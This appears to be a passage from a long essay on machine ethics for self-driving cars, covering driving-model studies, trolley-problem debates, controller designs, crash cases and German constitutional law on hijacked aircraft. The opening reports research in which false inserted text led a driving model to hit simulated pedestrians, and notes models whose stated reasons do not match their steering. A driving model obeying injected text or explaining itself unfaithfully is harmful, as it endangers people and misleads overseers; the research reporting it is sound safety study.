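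Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, did respond to the meaning of the text. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead while the road was empty, the model drove 20 metres less in about six seconds than it otherwise would have. They then put a real obstacle in the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three out of four, though it had always stopped without the false text. It still stopped for a parked car. If a car acts on its stated reasons, it will do so even when they are mistaken. The simulator's images were unlike those in NVIDIA's training data, so the model may have relied on the text more than it would on a real street.

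*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect using recordings of real traffic. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's explanation moved its path at most a fifth as far as blanking out its cameras did. The explanation also seemed to be a poor guide to the model's steering. In 155 scenes it specified left or right, but the path ended on that side in only 71, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Another model, AutoVLA, followed its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, though changing the content of its explanation affected it less than deleting the explanation did.

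The result for Alpamayo 1.5 may be too harsh. Manalu and colleagues looked at which side the path ended on, so a car that moved left around a lorry and then returned to its lane could count as a failure. The two studies suggest that the model's words somewhat influence its speed, but their influence on its steering is less certain.

Models that are better at answering questions about causes don't necessarily drive better either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify which things in a street scene were affecting the car and what would happen if those things changed. The best model got 70.6 per cent right, and four did worse than guessing. The models that answered better were no more accurate at planning paths.

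*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking, while the car drives, whether its words match its path. This check could catch a car that announces a stop and then accelerates, but ORION would have passed it most of the time.

### What language models say about driving dilemmas

These tests concern ordinary driving. To test language models on moral choices, researchers often use dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that in early tests the models frequently refused to engage with the dilemmas because of safety training. A car can't refuse, because if its computer returns no answer, the car continues along its last path or follows a default that somebody else chose.

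*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models come closer to human preferences, even after allowing for differences in their ability to reason. But a model can match human preferences without being consistent. If 80 per cent of people would spare the child, a model that spares her in 80 per cent of its runs matches the public exactly, but it treats identical cases differently. The human split comes from disagreement between people, each of whom may be consistent.

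Wording can also change a model's answer. In a 2025 study of moral dilemmas more generally, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that most of the language models they tested tended to answer "no", so a model could reverse its advice when the researchers reversed the question. People in the study didn't tend to do this. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) raises the stricter question of whether a model that has adopted one ethical stance applies it coherently from case to case, which an engineer who told a model to be a utilitarian would need to know.

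It is less clear whether longer reasoning changes the answers. Comparing models that reason well with models that reason badly can't answer this, because they differ in other ways too. Researchers would have to give one model the same dilemma many times, with short and long limits on its reasoning, and compare any change with its ordinary variation between runs. A 2025 study of some 600 trolley problems by Keenan Samway and colleagues did find that timing affects the reasons models give. In the reasoning they wrote before answering, models tended to appeal to duties, but their explanations afterwards shifted towards consequences. An investigator who asked such a model after a crash why it had swerved might get a different kind of reason from the one it wrote beforehand.

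At least one developer prefers judgement to theory. In its January 2026 constitution for the language model Claude, Anthropic says it cares more about Claude's ethical practice than its theorising, and wants Claude to weigh considerations quickly and sensibly when making decisions. Anthropic wrote the document for a general-purpose assistant, not for collision control. It also included a few absolute prohibitions, reasoning that firm rules make most sense where mistakes are so serious that people need to predict and check what the system will do. The same reasoning supports firm rules for a car that must choose whom to endanger.

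## Do self-driving vehicles face such choices, and what do they do?

Some philosophers and engineers doubt that a car will often have to choose whom to endanger. In "Never Mind the Trolley" (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich pointed out a tension in the cases people imagine. The car must be unable to avoid a crash yet have enough control to decide whom it hits, and a car with that much control could usually have stopped.

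Whether a self-driving car could have stopped in time depends on its speed. Suppose the car has to move two metres sideways to miss someone, and its tyres let it brake or accelerate sideways at up to 8 metres per second squared. The sideways move takes 0.71 seconds at any speed, so the distance needed to swerve grows in proportion to speed, while the distance needed to stop grows with the square of speed.

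| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 5.9 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 9.8 m |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 19.6 m |

Himmelreich's point is strong in town but weak on a fast road. Below about 41 km/h, a car with room to swerve clear also has room to stop, so it needn't endanger anyone else by swerving. The exception is when someone is at the edge of the car's path, because a smaller swerve can then avoid them even when the car can't stop in time. At 100 km/h, there is a stretch of nearly 29 metres, about a second of driving, in which the car can still swerve clear but can no longer stop.

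Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue in "Doubting Driverless Dilemmas" (2020) that these dilemmas are rare and that a car would have trouble recognising one. When dilemmas are rare, even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one emergency in 10,000 is a true dilemma, and the software wrongly reports a dilemma in 1 per cent of the others. It would report about 100 false dilemmas for each true one. A special routine for choosing a victim would mostly run when the car could have braked and hurt nobody.

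Heather Roff argues in "The Folly of Trolleys" (2018) that a self-driving car makes a long series of small choices rather than one big one. Its planning software has incomplete information and uses a value function, which scores how good it is to be in each situation, to guide those choices. Roff would rather ask what the designers put into that function. A penalty for being close to a cyclist, for example, affects every overtaking manoeuvre the car makes.

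Himmelreich also prefers ordinary cases, such as a car approaching a pedestrian crossing with limited visibility. If the car slows from 50 to 30 km/h for the last 100 metres, the trip takes 4.8 seconds longer. For a fleet that makes a million such approaches a day, the delay adds up to about 1,300 hours, and somebody has to decide whether preventing injuries justifies that delay.

### The bus on the bridge

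Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, argues that self-driving cars do face such choices. Even a car with perfect sensors will sometimes crash, because people and animals do things it can't predict. When the car can't avoid injuring someone, he argues, the response its programmers chose in advance has a moral component.

Goodall adapts an example from Gary Marcus in which a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but only for its own occupant. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past, which works only if the bus swings back and otherwise causes a severe crash for both. Goodall suggests a primitive formula that weights the severity of each possible outcome by its probability, as he also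 does in his later case for risk management. He calls the severity scores the most morally difficult part.

Some invented scores show why. A severe injury counts as 10, a moderate one as 4 and a minor one as 1. Suppose the head-on crash injures the car's one occupant moderately and everyone on the bus slightly, while squeezing past fails 80 per cent of the time, with a score of 10 for the occupant and 2 for each person on the bus. With five people on the bus, driving off the bridge scores 10, hitting the bus 9 and squeezing past 16, so a car that picks the lowest score hits the bus. With twenty, the scores are 10, 24 and 40, so the car drives its occupant off the bridge to spare twenty people minor injuries. An engineer who finds that monstrous has a moral objection to adding up small harms, and better sensors won't remove it.

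Geoff Keeling defends such examples in "Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles" (2020). He argues that a case can be useful even if it never happens, because simplified cases let people test one moral principle at a time. In the bus example, only the number of passengers changes between the two versions, so that number must be what reverses the answer. In a real crash, the speeds, injuries and probabilities would change too. But a principle that looks right when outcomes are certain may need further rules when they are only probable, as prohibitions on killing do. These cases can therefore only be the beginning of a design.

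Crash statistics give an upper limit on how often drivers face a choice about who dies. Goodall uses American figures for 2009, when fatal crashes involved 45,435 vehicles, or one for every 65 million miles driven. If one in a thousand of those drivers had a real choice of victim, there were about 45 such choices that year. The one-in-a-thousand share is a guess, because American records of fatal crashes include what a driver tried to avoid but not whom else she could have hit.

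In 2021, Waymo's engineers simulated their driverless system in reconstructions of fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona. When it replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 per cent and made another 10 per cent less severe. In the rest, another vehicle struck it from behind. A car in that position has little to decide, much like the car in Goodall's example, which is boxed in at a red light while a distracted lorry driver approaches. However, Waymo tested its own system, and fatal crashes involving human-driven cars may not resemble those that driverless cars will have.

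On this evidence, De Freitas and colleagues are probably right that these choices are rare, but Goodall is right that the software will still do something when one arises. A rule to brake and stay in lane is also a decision about who gets hurt, and its designers should be able to defend it.

### Duties with a price

Sarah Thornton, Chris Gerdes and colleagues at Stanford built a steering controller that made the resemblance between engineering and ethics explicit. In "Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control" (2017), they treated duties as constraints and consequences as costs. In simplified form, a controller of this type solves the following problem many times a second:

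$$\min \sum_k \left( w_1 e_k^2 + w_2\,\Delta\delta_k^2 + W\sigma_k \right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad l_k - \sigma_k \le e_k \le r_k + \sigma_k,\ \ \sigma_k \ge 0.$$

Here $e_k$ is how far the car will be from its intended path at step $k$, and $\Delta\delta_k$ is the change in steering. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the penalties for leaving the path and for jerking the wheel. The limits $l_k$ and $r_k$ mark the edges of the free space, so the duty not to hit anything becomes a requirement to stay between them.

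Engineers have to decide which requirements are constraints the car must obey and which are penalties it weighs against other goals. Suppose a van has broken down on a two-lane road with a solid line in the middle. If the rule against crossing the line is a constraint, the car waits until someone moves the van. If crossing only adds a penalty, the car goes round once the oncoming lane is clear, as most human drivers would. The penalty can also vary with the vehicle's job, so it could be smaller for an ambulance than for a taxi.

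The term $\sigma_k$, called slack, measures how far the car breaks the constraint, and $W$ is a very large penalty for doing so. Without slack, the computer would find no solution when every path hits something, which is when the car most needs one. But slack also lets the car trade the duty against its other objectives. If $W$ is 1,000 per metre, overlapping an obstacle by 5 centimetres adds a penalty of 50, and the car will accept the overlap if every path that avoids it adds 60 more in other penalties.

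A Kantian wouldn't recognise that as a duty. The design takes the form of its constraints from Kant and the form of its costs from utilitarianism, but leaves out Kant's tests for finding duties and utilitarianism's measure of well-being. Engineers therefore have to supply both the duties and the costs.

### Rules in ranked order

Andrea Censi, one of De Freitas's co-authors on the 2020 paper, also co-wrote "Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks" (2019), which addresses what a car should do when it can't satisfy all its rules. The paper represents each rule as a function $r$ that measures how badly a trajectory breaks the rule, with 0 for perfect compliance. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more badly than $y$ does, $y$ breaks some higher-ranking rule more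 badly than $x$ does.

A self-driving car's rulebook might treat hitting a person as worse than hitting a vehicle, and hitting a vehicle as worse than leaving the lane. The car might then have to choose between staying in its lane and hitting a pedestrian at 5 km/h, or swerving across the line and hitting a parked car at 20 km/h. Swerving breaks two rules, but staying breaks a more important one, so the car swerves.

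This method uses no weights, so no number of scratched cars can outweigh a pedestrian. But it has the same fault that Goodall found in ranked prohibitions. If the rule about pedestrians scores the speed of impact, the car would wreck a parked car to hit a pedestrian at 4.9 km/h instead of 5. Designers can write the rule to ignore differences that small, but they then have to decide how small is small enough, which requires the trade-off they wanted to avoid.

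Censi and colleagues don't require designers to rank every pair of rules. A rulebook might leave "keep clear of pedestrians" and "keep clear of cyclists" unranked. If one trajectory is better for the pedestrian and another for the cyclist, the rulebook ranks neither above the other. A city can add a ranking later without changing the order that others have agreed on. This is useful when people agree on much of the order but not the rest, as seems to be true of road safety.

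The philosophical theory closest to a rulebook is that of W. D. Ross, who held in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and that these can conflict. Ross thought no fixed ranking could settle the conflicts, because the more pressing duty varies from case to case and people have to judge each one. A rulebook also lists several duties, but its designers rank them in advance instead of leaving conflicts to case-by-case judgement.

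### A formula for not being at fault

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that does not rank victims. Under these rules, a car must not hit the vehicle ahead or cut in recklessly. It must give way even to someone who wrongly takes its right of way, be careful where its view is limited, and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

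The rules become formulas. The minimum gap behind another car is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, during which it may still be accelerating at $a$. The front car may brake as hard as $b_{\max}$, while the rear car commits itself to braking at $b_{\min}$ or harder. Suppose both travel at 50 km/h, the response time is half a second, $a$ is 2 metres per second every second, $b_{\min}$ is 4 and $b_{\max}$ is 8. The gap has to be about 23 metres.

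Designers can prove that cars won't run into one another if every car obeys the rules and the assumptions hold. The proof doesn't help them choose the assumptions. Raising $b_{\min}$ from 4 to 8 cuts the gap to 9 metres, so more cars fit on the road, but each has to brake twice as hard, which is uncomfortable for its passengers and dangerous on ice. Designers have to weigh everyone's convenience against a few people's safety when they choose this value.

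RSS resembles contract theory because it requires each driver to do what the others need in order to drive safely. Its rules don't depend on how many people a crash would hurt or how badly. On the bridge, the bus has caused the danger, and driving off the edge would only replace one crash with another, so RSS doesn't require it. The car brakes whether the bus is carrying one person or fifty. RSS also doesn't specify which of two pedestrians to avoid when the car can't miss both.

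### Claims on the car

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, want the car to choose between the people it might injure. In their Ethical Valence Theory, everyone near the car has a moral claim on how it behaves. The more severely the car would injure someone, the stronger that person's claim, so a pedestrian often has a stronger claim than a passenger behind an airbag. Each person also has a valence, a ranking based on features that the designers select, and the car responds to the strongest claims.

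The features can include being the car's passenger. Evans and colleagues think a passenger reasonably expects some partiality from a car that acts on her behalf, but not that it will ignore everyone else. They leave the other features open, naming age and profession as possibilities. They also note that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected distinctions by personal characteristics. Without those distinctions, little more than categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian" would remain.

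The theory draws on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. It adopts Scanlon's restriction that objections must come from single individuals, so the car doesn't add different people's claims together. This gives a better answer in the bridge case than Goodall's formula did. The worst injury to anyone is 10 if the car drives off the bridge and 4 if it hits the bus, so the car hits the bus even if a hundred people on board would suffer minor injuries.

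The same restriction is awkward when the injuries are equal. If the car has to kill either one pedestrian or five, and everyone has the same valence, the strongest claims on each side are equally strong. Evans and colleagues also say that the car should satisfy as many claims as possible, which would favour the five, but it is hard to see how the car could do this without counting people in some way.

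They acknowledge that they drop an important part of Scanlon's theory, in which agents themselves ask which principles others could reasonably reject. They describe a division of labour in which the designers ask this question and the car acts on the principle they install, "which may or may not satisfy" Scanlon's conditions. Mill's sailors relied on the same division.

### Has the law already answered?

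In later work with engineers at Ford, Gerdes argued that a driverless car rarely needs its own moral theory, because traffic law and the duty of care already contain one. The duty of care requires drivers to take reasonable precautions to avoid harming anyone on the road. A driverless car should obey traffic rules because other people rely on it to do so. If someone breaks the rules and steps in front of the car, it should do what it reasonably can to avoid them. It may cross a solid line to do so if the other lane is clear, but it may not hit somebody else to save them.

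This rule settles many of the philosophers' cases. The car doesn't mount the pavement to save six people who walked out without looking, and it doesn't need to assign a value to each life. Its sensors only have to detect whether a space is empty, which is easier than working out who is in it and how badly they would be hurt.

But some of the answers are hard to accept. If the only way to avoid killing five careless pedestrians is to risk bruising one careful one, the principle seems to forbid taking that risk. And the five might be small children, whom few people would blame for running into a road. Sometimes nobody has broken a rule, as when a motorcyclist skids on spilled oil, and then nobody has a weaker claim under the law. Evans and colleagues also point out that dilemmas often arise in situations the law doesn't cover.

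A more serious difficulty is that the duty of care calls for reasonable precautions without specifying them, and an engineer has to enter a specific speed. Thornton, Gerdes and colleagues took up this problem themselves in 2018, with a controller for approaching a crossing where a parked vehicle might hide a pedestrian. They asked how the car should balance safety, legality and making progress on its journey. Traffic law sets a maximum speed for that road, but the car still needs a rule for how far below it to drive.

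### Checking rules while a robot runs

The designs described so far build ethics into the planner. Other engineers leave the planner alone and add a separate program that checks ethical rules during operation. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, did this for a robot meant to guide patients with diabetes through their diet and exercises. They wrote nine rules, each with a default and exceptions. Under one rule, if a patient isn't exercising, the robot should show the next exercise after a minute's rest. If she did fewer repetitions than expected, it should encourage her instead. If it has already encouraged her, it should ask what she wants, and if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it should stop the session and call a nurse. When several exceptions apply, the last one takes precedence.

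The system took 76 milliseconds on average, with a range of 63 to 104, to issue an instruction after conditions changed. A car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in that time. Working out what the rules required took less than 2 of the 76 milliseconds. De Sanctis and colleagues suspect that passing data between programs took up much of the rest, as it did in the driving software that He and Shi timed.

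The test conditions were less demanding than a street. A small wheeled robot stood in for the care robot, the software supplied invented conditions in place of sensor readings, and the rules ran on a separate workstation connected wirelessly. The system gave the expected instruction in all 750 test cases. This shows that it followed its rules correctly, but the evidence that the rules were good came from interviews with four academics. De Sanctis and colleagues also say that the robot's ordinary programming should handle severe physical problems, so even in this system the most urgent cases would be handled outside the ethical rules.

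Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, tried a learned check on a simulated robot arm. A language model, trained on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, reads a description of the arm's task and estimates the probability $p$ that it is unsafe. The program then computes a risk score,

$$R = 0.6\,p + 0.2\,U + 0.2\,V,$$

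where $U$ is the model's uncertainty and $V$ is the variance of its probabilities. If $R$ reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position.

Despite its title, the paper gives no delay in milliseconds alongside its results. The classifier was right about 73 per cent of the time. Of 1,285 descriptions that it should have marked as unsafe, it passed 419, or about a third. Its errors on new examples grew as training went on, a sign that it was memorising. It also uses only the description of the task, so if the description says "move the box to the shelf", it won't detect that a child has walked up to the shelf. The rule-based system is clearly stronger, but nobody has yet shown that either system could check a car's decisions in an emergency.

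### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

A Waymo car's collision with a child in Santa Monica is a better test of what the trolley dispute leaves out. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of an elementary school and turned left into 24th Street. According to the NTSB, five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and ran across the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

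Official accounts differ on one detail. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, says she ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while the accident investigators describe a queue at a stop sign. The difference matters a little for writing rules, because a double-parked car near a school is itself a warning, unlike an ordinary queue.

The investigators give only one of the three speeds, the 17 mph at which the car approached. The other two, under 6 mph at impact and about 14 mph for an attentive human, come from Waymo. The company says the 14 mph figure comes from a peer-reviewed model but doesn't name it. It may be the model Waymo has used for years to compare its system with an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. Kusano (2023) says real drivers can't achieve this state, because they will always spend some time not looking at the road. If Waymo did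 use that model, it compared its car with someone better than any actual driver, which favors the humans.

The model is less generous in another respect. If the car and the imagined driver brake equally hard, at 8 metres per second every second, the three speeds imply that the human starts braking only about a quarter of a second later. Everything else is the same, including the initial speed of 17 mph. The model therefore compares reactions and leaves out the choice of speed, though a careful parent who knew the school might have been driving more slowly.

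Simple arithmetic shows how much that could matter. With steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Waymo's car slowed from 17 mph to at most 6, and $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$, so it could have stopped in the same distance from any speed up to $\sqrt{253}$, or about 15.9 mph. At 15 mph it would have stopped before reaching her. The imagined human driver would have had to be going about 12 mph to stop in time. These are estimates, since real braking isn't perfectly steady and the girl kept moving. The speed limit was 25 mph where the car hit her, but 15 mph in a school zone that ended about 40 feet before that point. In a study of speeding by human drivers, Waymo (2023) itself said that 5 mph can make a big difference to whether a collision happens and how bad it is.

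Nothing reported so far suggests that the car had to choose between the girl and someone else in the last second. It had no passenger to protect, and braking was the obvious response under every ethical theory. The choices that bear on her injury came earlier. Waymo had chosen to serve a school's front entrance while children were arriving, and to send the car on past a line of waiting vehicles. Its engineers had chosen, directly or through training, how fast a car should pass such a line and what it should predict might come out from behind it. They had also decided whether a car should speed up at the end of a 15 mph zone when children are still there.

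The theories do apply to those choices. A strict constraint might forbid a car ever to pass a place from which a hidden child could run out too suddenly for it to stop. If the child needs half a second to reach the car's path and the car takes 0.2 seconds to react, it has 0.3 seconds to brake, so it must be travelling at about 5 mph or less. Following that rule beside every queue and parked van in a city would make driving nearly pointless. A utilitarian would compare the delay with the injuries. Slowing from 17 to 12 mph for 100 metres adds about five and a half seconds, and an empty car has no passengers to delay. A contract theorist might ask whether a parent on 24th Street could reasonably reject a rule that lets cars pass at 17 mph. All three approaches favour driving more slowly there than the law required.

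School districts in Atlanta and Austin have asked Waymo to make a broader choice and not operate while children are travelling to and from school, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). They complained that its cars were passing stopped school buses. Austin had documented 23 cases, some of them after Waymo changed its software to prevent them. Waymo had revised its written orders, as Plato's physician did, but the new orders seem to have needed revision too.

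NHTSA has asked Waymo how it maps school zones and sets speeds in them, and how its cars recognise children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers. The accident investigators' preliminary account gives no probable cause. A later Reuters report about the buses, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026), mentions NHTSA's investigation of the collision but gives no result.

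## What does the law require of life-and-death decisions made in seconds?

If a human driver had hit the girl in Santa Monica, a court would have considered how little time the driver had. American courts call this allowance the sudden-emergency doctrine, and English lawyers call it the agony of the moment. Someone who faces a danger with no time to think only has to act as a reasonable person might in the same position, even if a person thinking calmly would have chosen better. Experiments on hurried choices give the doctrine some support, since people make more slips when they have one second to choose than when they have four.

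American law students often meet the doctrine in *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.*, a New York case of 1941. An armed robber fleeing his victim jumped into a taxi and ordered the driver to drive on. The driver set off, then braked suddenly and jumped out while the cab was still moving. It rolled onto the pavement and hit a mother and her two small children, slightly injuring them. They sued the taxi company and lost. The judge accepted that jumping out of a moving cab might ordinarily be negligent, but found that the driver had faced an emergency "not of his own making" and had only a moment to escape it.

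### Can a manufacturer plead an emergency?

The judge's phrase limits the doctrine. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, adds that someone who causes an emergency may be liable for it even if they then act reasonably. The doctrine also gives little help to people who should have seen the emergency coming. In 2001, New York's highest court refused to apply it to a driver who slid down an icy hill into another car, because he knew the weather had been getting worse. William Prosser, who wrote the standard American textbook on accident law, thought a driver who sees a child on the kerb may have to expect the child to dash into the road.

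A manufacturer has a weaker defence than the driver on the ice, because it knows that children run into roads near schools and can simulate the event thousands of times before it sells a car. Although the car has only half a second to react, a court would examine the conduct of people who had years to prepare. They could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular event, such as a light aircraft landing across the carriageway, but that defence would rest on ignorance rather than a shortage of time.

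Uber's engineers decided in advance how long one of their test cars would wait before reacting to danger. In March 2018 the car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her. It recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second because Uber had programmed a delay to keep the car from reacting to false alarms. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

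In a 2015 video, the philosopher Patrick Lin described the moral difference between a human driver's reaction and a programmed one. He imagined a self-driving car boxed in on a motorway when a heavy object falls off the lorry in front. The car can carry straight on, swerve into an SUV or swerve into a motorcyclist. Lin says everyone would regard any of these as a panicked reaction if a person were driving, but the same move would look "more like premeditated homicide" if a programmer had instructed the car to make it.

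Lin is right that the programmer loses the excuse of panic, but the comparison with homicide is too harsh. Planning usually makes a killing worse because it shows how determined the killer was. An engineer who plans for a crash may be trying to keep everyone alive, and one who refused to would be more to blame, because careful design requires such planning.

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, in "The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars" (2016), explain why the trolley problem is a poor model for this kind of planning. Manufacturers, regulators and others prepare for crashes together and can consider anything they think relevant, while the person at the trolley's lever decides alone, on the spot, knowing only a few facts. The trolley problem also leaves out legal and moral responsibility, which nobody can ignore after a real crash. Like Goodall, they note that its outcomes are certain,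 unlike those of real crashes.

Courts usually deal with the manufacturer's share of responsibility through product liability. In many American states, an injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The European Union's new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, the injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. The agony of the moment has little relevance under either approach, because both examine the product that people designed.

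### Do faster machines owe more?

American courts expect people with unusual skill or knowledge to use it. A racing driver who hits a cyclist she could easily have steered around can't defend herself by arguing that an ordinary driver would have hit him too. By the same reasoning, a car that has sensors facing every direction and reacts in a fifth of a second should have to do more than a person could.

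In 2016, the logician Selmer Bringsjord and a colleague argued that self-driving cars will act on knowledge that people don't have, at speeds people can't match, and that this makes an old objection to utilitarianism, that it demands too much, far stronger. Someone on the way to the shops who has just given money to a famine appeal would have to stop to help a beggar, then volunteer at a shelter, and would never get any shopping done. A network of cars would notice many more chances to do good. If each car had to do whatever had the best results, it would keep abandoning its passenger's journey to help somebody else. Bringsjord concluded that engineers should not build such cars on utilitarian principles.

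The law avoids most of this difficulty because it separates the duty to take care from any duty to help others. In Britain and most American states, a driver has no general duty to rescue a stranger from a danger that she didn't cause. Greater ability makes her duty of care more demanding, but it doesn't give her an unlimited duty to help. German law does require people to help in an accident, but only where they can reasonably be expected to. A taxi that drove its passenger across the country to prevent a distant crash would be doing far more than that law requires. So a carmaker can accept that its cars should brake better than people do without accepting that they should look for people to save.

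### The hijacked aircraft

The best-known legal ruling on deciding quickly whether to kill some people to save others concerns aircraft. On 5 January 2003, an armed man took over a powered glider, circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a phone call to the United States. Police evacuated the tall buildings while a helicopter and two fighter jets flew around him. After a little over half an hour, it was clear that he was confused and acting alone. He made the call, landed and gave himself up.

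With this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, the German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act that took effect in January 2005. It allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that someone was going to use to kill people, if there was no other way to stop it. The air force first had to inspect the aircraft and try to warn and divert it. If that failed, it could force the aircraft off course or fire warning shots. Six frequent flyers complained to the country's highest court that the law allowed the state to kill them if someone hijacked their plane.

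They won when the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the power void on two grounds. One was that the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons inside the country for this purpose. The constitution also required the whole cabinet to decide when a disaster threatened more than one state, while the Act let the minister decide alone if time was short, which parliament expected to be the usual case. The judges did not accept urgency as a reason to relax this requirement. They reasoned that if there was generally no time for the cabinet to decide, the government generally couldn't use such a measure.

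The judges could have stopped there, but parliament can amend the constitution to give the armed forces new powers. It can't amend away the protection of human dignity, so the judges considered dignity too. Lepsius writes in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft* that they decided more than they had to by doing so. In 2012 the Court relaxed its ban on military weapons to allow them in exceptional catastrophes, but did not change its ruling on dignity.

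The Court's second ground was that the state would treat passengers and crew as "mere objects of its rescue operation for the protection of others". They couldn't escape or influence what happened, and the state would dispose of their lives without consulting them. Parliament argued that the hijacker had made them into objects and that the state was only reacting. The judges held that the state would also be treating them as objects.

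The judges also rejected the idea that people who board a plane agree to be shot down if it is hijacked, and the government's suggestion that hostages become part of the weapon. The strongest argument for the Act was that the passengers were about to die anyway. The judges answered that a person's dignity doesn't depend on how long she has left to live. They accepted that the state must protect the people on the ground too, but held that it may use only constitutional means.

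The shortage of time strengthened the case against the Act. An airliner can cross Germany at its widest point in about 45 minutes, and the order to shoot would have had to pass through several levels of officials. Pilots told the Court that an interceptor's crew can see little of what is happening inside an airliner, even in good weather. Cabin crew added that the situation there can change "within minutes or even seconds". To act in time, a minister would probably have had to give the order on suspicion, without waiting for certainty.

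The judges allowed an exception for aircraft carrying only attackers or nobody at all. An attacker can end the danger by turning away or landing, so any remaining doubt about his intentions is his responsibility. The constitution's protection of dignity would therefore not have ruled out shooting down the man over Frankfurt, though the danger to people below would have been a strong reason not to shoot.

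### How Kantian was the ruling?

The Court's language sounds like Kant's ban on using a person as a mere means. Sorgner, in *Kant, Nietzsche and the Moral Prohibition of Treating a Person*, says Kant's idea justifies the ban on shooting, and argues that German law should change. The historical link to Kant is less direct, because the judges cited their own earlier decisions for the formula that the state may not make anyone a mere object. Von der Pfordten (2009), in *On the Dignity of Man in Kant*, traces the formula to Günter Dürig, a jurist who wrote about dignity in 1956 without referring to Kant. Kant discussed human dignity in the *Groundwork* and in his later book on virtue, but not in his book on law.

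The judges described the passengers' deaths as a means of saving others. But shooting down the plane would save those people just as well if it were empty, so by the earlier test of the empty pavement the deaths are a side effect. *Blind Spots*, a draft paper on Kant, distinguishes treating someone as a means from treating him as an obstacle, which is removing him because he is in the way. The second description fits the passengers better. That doesn't make shooting them down permissible, because a person treated as an obstacle isn't treated as an end either, but the judges needed a further argument to show that the state may never do it.

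Critics object most strongly to the consequences of the Court's rule. Suppose a hijacked plane with 100 people on board is certain to hit a tower with 1,000 people inside. If the air force shoots it down over open country, 100 people die instead of 1,100. Following the rule extends the passengers' lives by a few minutes at most, while everyone in the tower dies. *Shooting Down Hijacked Airplanes?*, a comment on the ruling, discusses this as the "absolutization" of human dignity.

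The objection is powerful when the outcome is certain, but the judges had good evidence that it seldom would be. A minister who wanted only to minimise expected deaths would shoot once the chance of a crash into the tower rose above 100 in 1,100, or about 9 per cent. At that level of suspicion, in more than nine cases out of ten he would kill 100 people who would otherwise have landed safely. Parliament had set a much higher standard of certainty, but it couldn't give the minister time to meet it. This uncertainty is a good reason to refuse him the power, even for someone who doubts that dignity rules it out in every case.

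The judges left open whether a pilot who shot anyway would be guilty of a crime. Ferdinand von Schirach put this question to audiences in his play *Terror*, in which a fighter pilot disobeys orders and shoots down an airliner with 164 people on board to save 70,000 in a stadium. When German television showed a film of the play in 2016, about 87 per cent of the viewers who voted acquitted him. Those viewers might still have opposed a law that let a minister order such an attack, because people can forgive an act without wanting the law to authorise it.

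### From aircraft to cars

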